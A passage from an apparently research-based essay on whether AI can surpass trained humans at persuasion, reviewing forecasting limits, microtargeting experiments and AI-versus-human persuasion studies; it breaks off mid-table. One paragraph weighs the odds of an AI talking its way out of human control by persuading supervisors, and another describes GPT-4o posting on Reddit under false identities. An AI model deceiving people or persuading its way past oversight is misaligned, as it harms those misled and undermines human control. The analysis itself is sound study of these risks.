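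The protein example is stronger because the earlier 40% came from specialists with computers, much like the team of trained humans with tools that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. It shows that a long plateau is poor evidence of a ceiling, but not that persuasion has no ceiling or that humans are far below it. A protein usually folds into much the same shape each time, and AlphaFold could learn from a large collection of shapes that laboratories had already determined. Nobody has a comparable collection of conversations labelled with what would have changed each person's mind.

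The post's other main objection is to how Narayanan and Kapoor define the human side. They compare AI with people who have AI to help them, and deny that AI is the more intelligent of the two in any useful sense. The post's author replies that this is true "by construction", because if the human side always includes the best available AI, every advance in AI also counts as an advance for humans, and AI can never pull ahead. Under this definition, a chatbot that could persuade anyone to buy anything would not count against the claim that human persuasion is near a ceiling, as long as a person was using it.

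The post compares this to the history of chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he was ready to stake his life on Garry Kasparov beating Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Kasparov then promoted "centaur" chess, in which a human and a program play as a team, and argued until at least 2017 that such teams could beat the strongest program. According to the post, the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

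This objection is stronger against Narayanan and Kapoor's general view of intelligence than against their prediction about persuasion, in which the human team has only "simple automated tools". An advanced chatbot is not a simple tool, so the prediction could still turn out to be wrong. Researchers could measure what people contribute by comparing an AI working alone with the same AI directed by a trained persuader. If the persuader added nothing, it would be strange to credit the team's success to human ability.

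The post also calls the persuasion prediction "baseless" and says events are already falsifying it. Both claims are too strong. The post's main evidence is a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually out-argued people in one-on-one debates. Those people were not trained persuaders, and agreeing with a debating partner doesn't require giving anything up.

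### Whether persuasion can be trained

Some people who expect AI to become superhuman at many other things raise a serious objection to this case. Language models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming partly through reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a problem and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This scoring is easy to automate because a computer can check a proof or run a program, but finding out whether a message persuades people requires testing it on them. Models have been trained on an enormous amount of text about people but have had little practice at influencing them, and learning to predict what someone will do next is different from learning which remark would change what they do.

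Feedback from real people is also noisy. Suppose that individual changes of attitude have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier invented example, and a developer wants to know whether one script beats another by one point. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each script needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 1² ≈ 6,300 people.

At 14 minutes each, the conversations with both groups would take about 2,900 hours. One human canvasser working eight hours a day, every day, would need a year. An AI could hold all the conversations in an afternoon, but someone would still have to find 12,600 people willing to talk to it.

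Beth Barnes argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* that persuasion and engagement are very suitable for machine learning because they are short-horizon tasks with plenty of feedback. People who think feedback is scarce seem to have different tasks in mind. An advertiser learns within seconds whether someone clicked, but anyone trying to change a person's vote or religion may wait months for a result, and by then many other influences will have affected it.

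A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that an AI with a good enough model of someone could get round the problem by trying many arguments on the simulated person and using whichever worked best. Researchers already use simulated users to evaluate AI systems' influence, because such tests are cheap enough to run regularly. But according to *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, automated tests mostly examine the model's side of the exchange. They can show that a model tried to manipulate someone, but not whether a real person would have given in.

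An AI that practised on simulated voters could become very good at persuading simulations but not people, unless the simulations captured the oddities of real voters. A similar problem arose in Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances, so success depends on anticipating other people. Burtell and Woodside describe an agent that Meta's researchers trained entirely by having it play against itself, in a version of the game without messages. It became very good at dealing with players like itself and surpassed human performance in two-player games, but it did extremely badly among programs that had learned from human games.

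Companies could also use the conversations they already have. A user might write, "I think this, but I'm open to changing my mind", and twenty minutes later, "You've convinced me". Such exchanges may be rare, but Altman told Cowen in October 2025 that about a tenth of the world used ChatGPT each week, so there would still be many of them. Chatbots have been tuned to their users' behaviour before. The makers of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot with 660 million users between 2014 and 2020, explicitly optimised it for the number of turns in a conversation. Its conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with nine when people texted each other.

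Xiaoice shows that a company can train a chatbot for engagement at enormous scale, but people can talk to a chatbot for hours without changing their minds about anything. Chat logs also lack a control group, and a user who writes "you've convinced me" may have been half convinced already or may want to end the conversation. The best evidence of a useful training signal comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that training models with a reward for persuasiveness made them more persuasive, though also less accurate. This rules out the strongest form of the objection, that nobody can train this skill at all, but it doesn't show whether the method would work for changes that happen slowly and demand more of people, where each piece of feedback takes months to arrive.

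### Beating experts and persuading anyone of anything

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean different things, so Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, divided persuasive ability into four rough tiers. The lowest is the median human. The second is the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat negotiating. The third is the human peak, and Linch's examples include Zhou Enlai at diplomacy and Bill Clinton at talking politics in person. The highest is systems meaningfully better than the human peak in several important ways.

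Linch's best guess was that current AI persuades better than the median human but worse than the median professional, if persuasion includes things like building relationships and starting movements. Experiments suggest it is more persuasive than that, and they may understate what the models can do because ethical rules restrict what researchers can let them try. But Linch gave more weight to how little influence AI seemed to have outside the laboratory. Two months later, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) gave separate estimates, placing AI between expert and peak human in the laboratory and between median and professional in the real world.

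Linch, who is very worried about AI persuasion, still thinks AI could pass the human peak in persuasion before long. But after new evidence of how fast AI research was accelerating, Linch now considers it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI research is fully automated. Altman had forecast a similar sequence, with superhuman persuasion arriving well before superhuman general intelligence.

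A system would reach Linch's top tier by being substantially better at politics than Clinton, who failed to persuade a great many people. The tier does not include hypnosis or irresistible arguments. *levels of superpersuasion* includes stronger powers, up to "arbitrary behavioural control", in which the right sounds could make a listener pick up an axe, but says it would be very surprising if that were possible. A chess program far stronger than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces, and an AI that can only send text may have a similar handicap. The post quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could construct ten words that would make him kill himself.

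The claim that human persuasion is near a ceiling could be false even if no AI can talk most people into anything. No experiment has shown an AI with that ability, and no human has ever had it. An AI that persuaded 30% of people to make a real sacrifice, where the best human teams managed 10%, would have far outperformed trained humans even though most people still refused. People who defend superhuman persuasion sometimes complain that critics refute only the extreme version, and the complaint is fair. But it is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat success with a small request as evidence for the extreme version. When an AI raises more money than professional fundraisers from people deciding what to do with a £1 bonus, it has beaten experts at that task, but the result doesn't show that it could get those people's savings or persuade the ones who gave nothing.

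## Whether an unpredictable audience limits persuasion as it limits forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor group forecasting and persuasion together because they think chance sets the limit in both. Simple algebra can split forecasting error into a part that skill can remove and a part that it can't. That split does not apply as cleanly to persuasion, because a persuader is trying to change the odds that a forecaster has to take as given.

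### The error no forecaster can remove

Suppose an event has a true probability p of happening and a forecaster gives it a probability q. A common way to score the forecast is to count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then square the gap between the outcome and q. The event happens with probability p, giving an error of (1 − q)², and otherwise the error is q². On average the error is therefore

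p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is the forecaster's mistake, and it disappears when q equals p. The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, which the forecaster can't change because it doesn't contain q. If p is 0.7 and the forecaster says 0.6, the expected error is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would score 0.21, so this fairly ordinary one can improve by only 0.01.

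In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure how much to allow for poor calibration, as when events that people call 70% likely happen more or less than 70% of the time. Calibration errors are part of the forecasting error that can be removed, so an AI could beat human forecasters by correcting them, without making the world any more predictable.

The "true probability" also depends on what anyone could know. Suppose a new kind of poll splits events that used to look 70% likely into two equal groups, one 90% likely and the other 50%. The irreducible error falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. Better data can therefore move the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. Similar scores also can't prove that forecasters have reached the limit, because they may all be missing the same information.

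### Where AI forecasting stands

Some of the best evidence that the limit of forecasting is close comes from sport and cinema. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting and prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models, using more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and about 100 films. The football model used only home advantage and the two teams' recent records. It typically missed the final points difference by 13.7 points, while the Las Vegas betting market missed by 13.3, which is 3% better. For films, a market was 6% more accurate than a model that used the number of screens and web searches. The researchers suggested that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

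Scott Alexander disputed how far this generalises in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). Sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games close, which makes the results hard to predict. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and rechecked the games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records, where the market's advantage was still small. Alexander was not convinced. He calculated that the football market's squared error was only about 0.04 lower than that of always guessing 50%, whereas professional forecasters on Metaculus, answering mostly geopolitical questions, beat the same standard by 0.13.

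He then estimated how much room is left, on a scale adapted from Metaculus scores. A superforecaster is someone with an exceptional forecasting record.

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Saying 50% every time | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best general AI model, used as released | 20 |
| Combined forecast of a crowd | 25 |
| Best AI system built for forecasting | 30 |
| Professional human superforecasters | 35 |
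| Best human team, in ideal conditions | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

Alexander used three comparisons, which he calls anchors, to guess the limit of AI forecasting. The limit is about 56 if AI's advantage over the best humans matches the markets' small advantage over simple models in the 2010 study. It is 65 if AI beats Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety beat the best forecasters of 2010. The third anchor, 85, comes from chess, where the best programs can now beat a top human despite a handicap worth 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this to three pawns and assumes that human forecasters fall similarly short of the best possible forecasting.

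Even 85 is far from perfect foresight. If a prediction market put an event at 50% and the event was going to happen, the three imagined AIs would on average put it at 54%, 56% and 62%.

These figures are rough because Alexander guessed some of the scores and relied partly on AI for the arithmetic. Samotsvety's score comes from its own published record, which Alexander calls "something of an advertisement". The scale is also logarithmic, so equal gaps don't represent equal progress. His anchors are guesses about progress of a familiar size, and he allows that AI could do much better or much worse. He puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

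AI had not overtaken the best human forecasters by July 2026, when Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the forecasting scores of the best AI systems at about 31 and those of top professionals at about 36. The AI figure is partly an extrapolation, but tournament results also suggest a close contest. In the spring Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans took the top two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, Preseen's AI was fortieth, but two other AIs and two humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Another Preseen entry won a tournament limited to finance. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, judged the best humans and the best AIs too close to separate, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans slightly ahead elsewhere. AI scores had been rising by about 0.9 points a month, and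 at that rate they would be well above those of top professionals by the middle of 2027.

So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting had not been disproved by that summer. They compare AI with trained teams that have tools, which puts the human standard closer to Samotsvety's 40 to 50 than to the professionals' 35. Alexander proposes using forecasting as a test case for their prediction about persuasion. If AI forecasting levels off near the best humans, he thinks they may also be right about persuasion, and if it keeps improving, he thinks people should worry that AI's persuasive ability will too. But this test is informative only if chance limits both skills in the same way.

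### Changing the odds instead of guessing them

A forecaster has to get each event right, but a persuader is scored on an average over many people, in which individual randomness largely cancels out. In the earlier invented example, a persuader moves people by 10 points on average, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20. If half of the people in the experiment meet the persuader, knowing which half explains only about 6% of the variation in how much everyone's attitudes change. The persuader still moves the audience by an average of 10 points, even though most of the variation between individuals is unexplained.

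A persuader can raise the share of people who act without being able to predict reliably which individuals will. Suppose 20% of people would sign a petition unprompted, 30% would sign after talking to an ordinary canvasser, and 60% would sign after talking to an exceptional one. The irreducible error in guessing whether a particular person will sign is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 with the ordinary canvasser and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 with the exceptional one. The exceptional canvasser has four times the effect, an increase of 40 percentage points rather than 10, even though the audience is slightly harder to predict.

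A more careful version of the argument from unpredictability comes from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny uncertainties grow exponentially. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) give the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days are less accurate than a guess based on historical climate records. They think some human behaviour is probably unpredictable for similar reasons. If so, even a superintelligence could not always tell how people would react to what it said, and would find it harder to "gain precise, long-term control over them".

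But the comparison with weather also shows that this protection is limited. Anyone can look up how wet July usually is, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next July. As Heninger and Johnson point out, the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its individual movements are not, and a political campaign or an advertiser mainly needs the statistics. They add that in some chaotic systems even the statistics change unpredictably. Public opinion may behave like this during a war or a financial panic, when a message that worked last month can stop working.

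Chance is a bigger obstacle to a persuader who needs particular people to say yes. An advertiser who wins over 60% of an audience has done extremely well. A plotter who needs ten specific officials to agree, with an independent 60% chance of persuading each, will succeed about 0.6% of the time. Even a 90% chance with each gives only a 35% chance of persuading all ten. This is somewhat reassuring on the question that concerns Narayanan and Kapoor, whether an AI could talk its way out of human control, but it depends on how many people have to agree and how many attempts the AI gets. If the AI needs to persuade only one supervisor out of ten, the same 60% chance with each makes success almost certain.

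### What it is worth to know your audience

Unpredictability limits a persuader who tries to choose the right message for each person. Suppose half the audience is type A and half is type B. Message X moves type A by 10 points and type B by 2, and message Y does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves the audience by an average of 6 points. A persuader who could identify everyone's type would send each person the better message and move them all by 10.

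If the persuader identifies people correctly 60% of the time, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, only slightly better than not trying. A persuader who relies on a bad stereotype and is right 40% of the time averages 5.2, which is worse than not trying.

Knowing the audience adds at most 4 points here, and a persuader will miss most of that gain if people are hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds for this gain. But a message that moved both types by 12 points would beat perfect matching, and its sender wouldn't need to know anything about the recipients. A low ceiling on predicting individuals therefore limits how much personalisation can add, but not how persuasive a single message for everyone can be.

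The gain from matching messages to people also depends on how differently they respond. If X moved the two types by 7 and 5 points and Y moved them by 5 and 7, perfect matching would add only 1 point. Harukawa (2021) interprets the 2016 advertising experiments this way, but notes that psychologists have found gains from fitting messages to their recipients.

### Experiments on microtargeting

Microtargeting means using personal data to choose or write a message for each recipient. It became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to aim advertisements at American voters in 2016. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) later measured what it could add (described in MIT News, *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*). They first tested many video advertisements about an immigration bill and universal basic income, a regular payment to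 everyone, on more than 23,000 people. They then showed more than 5,000 new people either the advertisement that had done best overall, one picked at random, or one chosen for them using a statistical model.

Choosing each person's advertisement by a single trait, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement, which is about the gain from perfect matching in the two-type example. Using more traits, up to four, added nothing. The benefit differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control". He also noted that political targeting is hard to improve because there is little feedback on votes.

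Tappin and colleagues' model had to choose from a fixed set of advertisements. A language model can write a new message for each person, which ought to help if the problem is too few suitable messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this with GPT-4 in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Participants described themselves, and the model immediately wrote a message of about 200 words using up to nine of their demographic and political traits. Other participants received a message that GPT-4 had written without personal data, or one tailored to traits they didn't have.

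Correctly tailored messages moved people by 4.83 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.226). Messages tailored to the wrong traits moved people by 3.12 points. On sanctions against China, the tailored message was significantly less persuasive than the untailored one, with an effect of 7.29 points against 11.94. Tailoring to more traits made no detectable difference.

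Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on the audience. GPT-4 may also have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately, or its training may have led it to reduce each group to its most common opinion, producing messages that struck people as stereotyped. A better model might not have these last two faults, so the researchers treat their result as a minimum for what AI targeting could do.

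*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports a similar result. AI changed attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, but neither microtargeting nor an interactive exchange clearly beat a single generic message. The interactive result matters because a chatbot that can ask people what they think need not guess their views from their age and party. In the two-type example, one good question might be enough to tell an A from a B.

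Other researchers rate targeting more highly. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues regard its benefits as well established. They found that political advertisements matched to people's personalities kept a persuasive advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. The literature review in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites four studies in which ChatGPT's messages worked better when fitted to the recipient's psychological profile, but also an experiment in which personalised messages worked only modestly better than a well-written generic one. GPT-4 also succeeded in one-on-one debates when it had personal information about its opponents, which is further evidence for tailoring.

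Personality may be a better guide than demographics to what will move someone, which could reconcile some of these findings. Even so, the gains from personalisation are mostly modest and depend on the issue. This would be expected if people are hard to read or respond in similar ways, and either would weaken the idea that a persuasive AI must work by finding each person's secret weakness. The modest gains do little to show that a better general argument is out of reach. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* argues that when personalisation works, it probably works in the same way as ordinary persuasion, by giving people relevant facts and evidence.

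### Predicting which message will work

A persuader who ignores individual differences still has to predict which message will work well on average. In principle, this is much easier than predicting how each person will respond, but experienced professionals are surprisingly bad at it.

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, collected 172 messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues, from legalising marijuana to border security, and measured their effects on a large sample of Americans. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better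 than chance. The public overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers allowed for that, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage. Highly experienced practitioners and people who considered themselves experts on the issue did no better.

Expertise sometimes improves forecasts. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of seven pro-mask messages more accurately than laypeople, though every group expected the messages to work better than they did.

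Poor prediction matters mainly when some messages work much better than others. The MIT thesis *What's at stake in political messaging?* concludes that campaign messages have minimal effects on average, but that one can be many times as effective as another with the same aim. Suppose a campaign has ten drafts whose true effects average 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2. Picking one at random would give 3 points on average. The best of ten is typically about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so picking it every time would give about 6.1. If the campaign's predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, picking the draft with the highest prediction would give about 4.5.

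Broockman and colleagues' evidence suggests that professionals who trust their intuition are close to the 3. A trained human can therefore be well short of the limit for a reason unrelated to irreducible error, since an experiment can reveal which draft is best. Many campaigns already run such experiments. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed an archive of 146 of them, in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. AI has less room to improve on a team that tests its messages this way than on a consultant who works from instinct.

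Such a team could use AI to test messages without recruiting anyone. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and it was at least as accurate as human forecasters. It also did well on studies that appeared after its training data ended, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

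However, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. This overestimate matters to a scientist estimating an effect, but much less to a persuader who only needs to know which draft is better. Bickley also warns that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages might still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing set.

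A correlation of 0.85 across 70 experiments may exaggerate how useful the model would be to a campaign. Some of it could come from distinguishing topics on which people are easily persuaded from topics on which they aren't, whereas a campaign has to choose among messages about one topic. GPT-4's correlations were lower in a second archive of very large studies that tested many interventions, though still comparable with those of pooled expert forecasts. Similarly, in a study that Woike co-authored, GPT-4's forecasts for one large experiment had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the averaged forecasts of 119 human experts. Forecasts that match the experts' would still be useful to a campaign that can't consult a hundred experts about every draft.

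The models predict less well where persuasion is more consequential. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, achieved 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but their system did poorly on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, examined simulations of an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The resemblance between simulated and human answers was a poor guide to whether the models predicted an intervention's effect, and choosing the most realistic simulation sometimes made the predictions worse. The mismatch was larger for behaviour than for attitudes, apparently because the models simulated people as acting in line with their opinions. A persuader who expected the same would have chosen badly in the British petition experiments,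 where the messages that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures.

More recent work still finds that simulations predict the direction of an effect better than its size. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the participants in foreign-policy experiments, some deciding alone and others after discussion. For groups, the simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons, but their size could be wrong. The researchers recommend using simulations to decide what to test on people. A persuader could likewise use them to discard weak drafts, then spend a limited budget for real experiments on the rest.

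### Limits that don't depend on chance

Even if chance doesn't cap persuasion, other things might, such as prior commitment. Party loyalty, for example, may explain Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero. The vote of a loyal voter with a 99% chance of voting Republican has an irreducible forecasting error of only 0.0099, so the voter is easy to forecast but very hard to persuade. The people who most resist persuasion may therefore be those whose behaviour is least random, which is the reverse of what the analogy with forecasting implies.

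People who already agree can't be persuaded much further, which may partly explain why Hackenburg and Margetts found almost no effect from any message about renewable energy, a cause with very high initial support. This limit applies equally to humans and AI, so studies of popular causes can make persuaders of very different ability look equally effective.

People also have to notice a message before it can work. *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* observes that many people pay little attention to what politicians tell them about policy. If one person in ten reads a message that moves its readers by 10 points, the whole audience moves by 1 point on average, and a message twice as effective would add only 1 more point.

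Finally, most experiments leave out rival persuaders. The research review *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* found that evidence that a policy doesn't work lowers support about as much as evidence that it works raises it. If AI doubled the effect of both sides' messages from 5 points to 10, and everyone heard both, support might not move. Each side would still be twice as persuasive as before, and a side that stopped using AI would lose ground.

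## How AI has compared with lay and expert persuaders in experiments

A persuader much better than trained humans could exist, and finding out requires direct comparison. Researchers were already comparing AI with human persuaders before ChatGPT appeared. AI was less persuasive than humans in the early experiments and roughly matched ordinary people in most of the next few. In 2026, it was more persuasive than every group of people it was tested against, including debating champions and professional canvassers.

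### Project Debater

In 2012 IBM began work on Project Debater, a system meant to debate a champion live. At its official debut in February 2019, it argued for subsidising preschool against Harish Natarajan, a former European university debating champion. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare and up to ten minutes to speak. The audience voted before and after the debate, and Natarajan won by gaining more votes.

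One vote is weak evidence, partly because most of the audience agreed with the machine before the debate began. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) note in *An autonomous debating system* that 79% already favoured subsidies, so the machine could win over at most 21%, while Natarajan could win over 87%. They also asked online raters to judge opening speeches on 78 topics without knowing where each speech came from. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic method, including one based on GPT-2, an early forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It came fairly close to human experts but scored significantly lower. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim called it "still somewhat inferior on average" to expert debaters. However, the raters judged how good each speech was, not whether it had changed their minds.

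Project Debater worked very differently from a modern chatbot. It searched some 400 million newspaper articles for relevant sentences, worked out which side each one supported, added general arguments that people had written or edited in advance, and assembled the result from a template. Sometimes it included arguments that were completely off topic, such as points about livestock when it was asked to support wider use of artificial insemination. It also discarded anything it had low confidence in, which could leave it with little material. Its best-rated debates averaged 1,496 words and its worst-rated 793.

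Slonim and colleagues concluded that debating lay outside AI's "comfort zone" and that "humans still prevail" there. They argued that, unlike chess, a debate often has no clear winner and no moves that a computer can easily score, and that there were too few records of structured debates to train a system on. They also thought it implausible that a machine could win with a strategy its audience couldn't follow. Language models have since overcome the shortage of debate records by learning from text of every kind.

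### Written arguments

In April 2024 Anthropic published a test of the simplest form of persuasion, a single written argument. It chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side. For each claim, three people each wrote a supporting argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Anthropic's models wrote arguments of the same length. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument, and then rated their support again.

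The human arguments were the most persuasive, but those by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, came close enough that chance could explain the difference. Each generation of models was more persuasive than the one before.

Two features of the test make this near-tie hard to interpret. The human writers were not experts in persuasion, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the AI may look more persuasive than it would have against experts. But the AI's score was an average over four sets of instructions, so it understates what the AI achieved with the set that was most persuasive overall. That set allowed the AI to invent facts and sources.

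OpenAI compared its models with users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. According to its 2025 safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI collected real posts and human replies, had its models reply to the same posts, and asked evaluators to grade the persuasiveness of each reply from 1 to 5. Models improved quickly on this test. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*, GPT-3.5, from 2022, was at the 38th percentile, and o1-mini, from September 2024, was at the 77th. By early 2025, three of OpenAI's models were between the 80th and 90th.

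A score at the 85th percentile means that a randomly chosen reply from the model has an 85% chance of getting a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply, not that the model is more persuasive than 85% of people. If the grades of both follow normal curves with the same spread, the model's average reply would beat about 93% of human replies. OpenAI reserved "clear superhuman performance" for scores far above the 95th percentile. On the same assumption, even a score of 95 would require an average reply better than 99% of human ones, so a model could score well below 95 and still be very good.

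The evaluators were also bystanders, and a reply that impresses a bystander may not persuade the person who holds the opinion. Researchers in Zurich later tested this by posting GPT-4o's replies on the forum itself without telling anyone. According to Linch, the model's accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users for changing people's minds, compared with about the 78th for the same model in one of OpenAI's own tests. But the replies used false identities, in one case a rape victim and in another a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical but more realistic because of this deception, since malicious persuaders will lie too. The deception also makes the study an unfair comparison of skill with human users who told the truth.

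### GPT-4 in live debates

In a debate, unlike in a single written argument, a persuader can respond to objections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Software randomly assigned each person a side and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The debates had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and lasted about ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

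GPT-4 with personal information about participants was clearly more persuasive than an ordinary human opponent. Participants who debated it had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with the other side (95% interval 26% to 161%), an increase that would turn a 50% chance into about 64%. Without personal information, GPT-4's advantage was 22%, with an interval from −16% to 77%, so it may have been no better than the humans. Human opponents who had the information did no better than those who didn't.

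Salvi and colleagues originally concluded that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. In September 2026 they found a calculation error. The p-value for that comparison should have been 0.07, not 0.04, so the difference is not significant at the usual threshold (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). The estimate still favours personalisation, but the study no longer establishes that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4's lead over human opponents when it had the information still stands.

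The human standard in these debates was low. People often become more attached to a position after defending it, and participants tended to finish closer to their assigned side in every condition except GPT-4 with personal information. The average human opponent therefore had little or no success. These opponents were online volunteers with a few minutes for each stage, often defending views they did not hold. When Salvi and colleagues looked only at opponents who agreed with their assigned side, GPT-4's advantage remained. They also suggested including competitive debaters and political campaigners in future tests.

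GPT-4 won even though its human opponents wrote longer texts. The researchers had told it to use only one or two sentences at each stage.

### Why the average experiment found a tie

By 2025 researchers could pool the results of several experiments in a meta-analysis. Huang and Wang had published one on AI and human persuasion in 2023, too early to include most research on models like GPT-4. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers seven papers, out of an initial 112, that compared a language model directly with humans and reported enough data. Together they had 17,422 participants and provided 12 comparisons.

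Because the studies used different scales, Hölbling and colleagues divided each difference between AI and humans by the standard deviation of the outcome. The pooled result looks like a precise tie, at 0.02 in AI's favour with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be an advantage of 0.4 points, with an interval from about −1 to 1.9.

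However, the 12 results differed far more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies. If AI wins by 5 points in one kind of contest and loses by 5 in another, the average difference is zero even though the two sides aren't equally good at either. The pooled studies included vaccination messages by GPT-3, health stories by GPT-4, political debates, propaganda, and a quiz. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the quiz, Claude was more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to succeed.

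These experiments can't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of using conversation instead of single messages. Every comparison with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, and every comparison with Claude used conversation. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but the subject also changed, from health in the single messages to politics in the debates.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of format, language model and subject by including all three in one statistical model. Together, these factors accounted for 82% of the differences between studies that were not due to chance. AI did much better in conversation than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. But the same analysis implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The statistical model estimated six numbers from 12 results, so it could easily have fitted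 noise, as Hölbling and colleagues warn.

They also added the studies one at a time in date order. Early studies put AI somewhat behind humans, and later ones raised the pooled estimate to slightly above zero. The rise may reflect better models or the switch to conversation. Either way, an average across models from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7 describes none of them well, and it was out of date as soon as a better model appeared. The human persuaders also varied, and included both online volunteers and the writers of real propaganda, so a pooled tie doesn't show which humans AI tied with. This matters a great deal because the near-ceiling claim is about trained persuaders.

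### AI against champions and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their experiment, published in June 2026 and revised that November, to give humans a much better chance. Its first three studies measured attitudes, and a fourth measured donations. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 295 human persuaders and several AI models talked with 6,923 people.

The attitude studies covered ten British policy issues. Persuadees were randomly assigned as they arrived, so human persuaders had to be online at the same time, during a four-hour window each day. The two sides took strict turns. A persuadee could leave after the second turn, but the typical conversation lasted six turns. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, with written instructions to persuade by providing information.

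The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to people with exceptional records. The table gives each group's effect on attitudes compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Selection, preparation and pay | Effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | Users of Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants | 4.7 |
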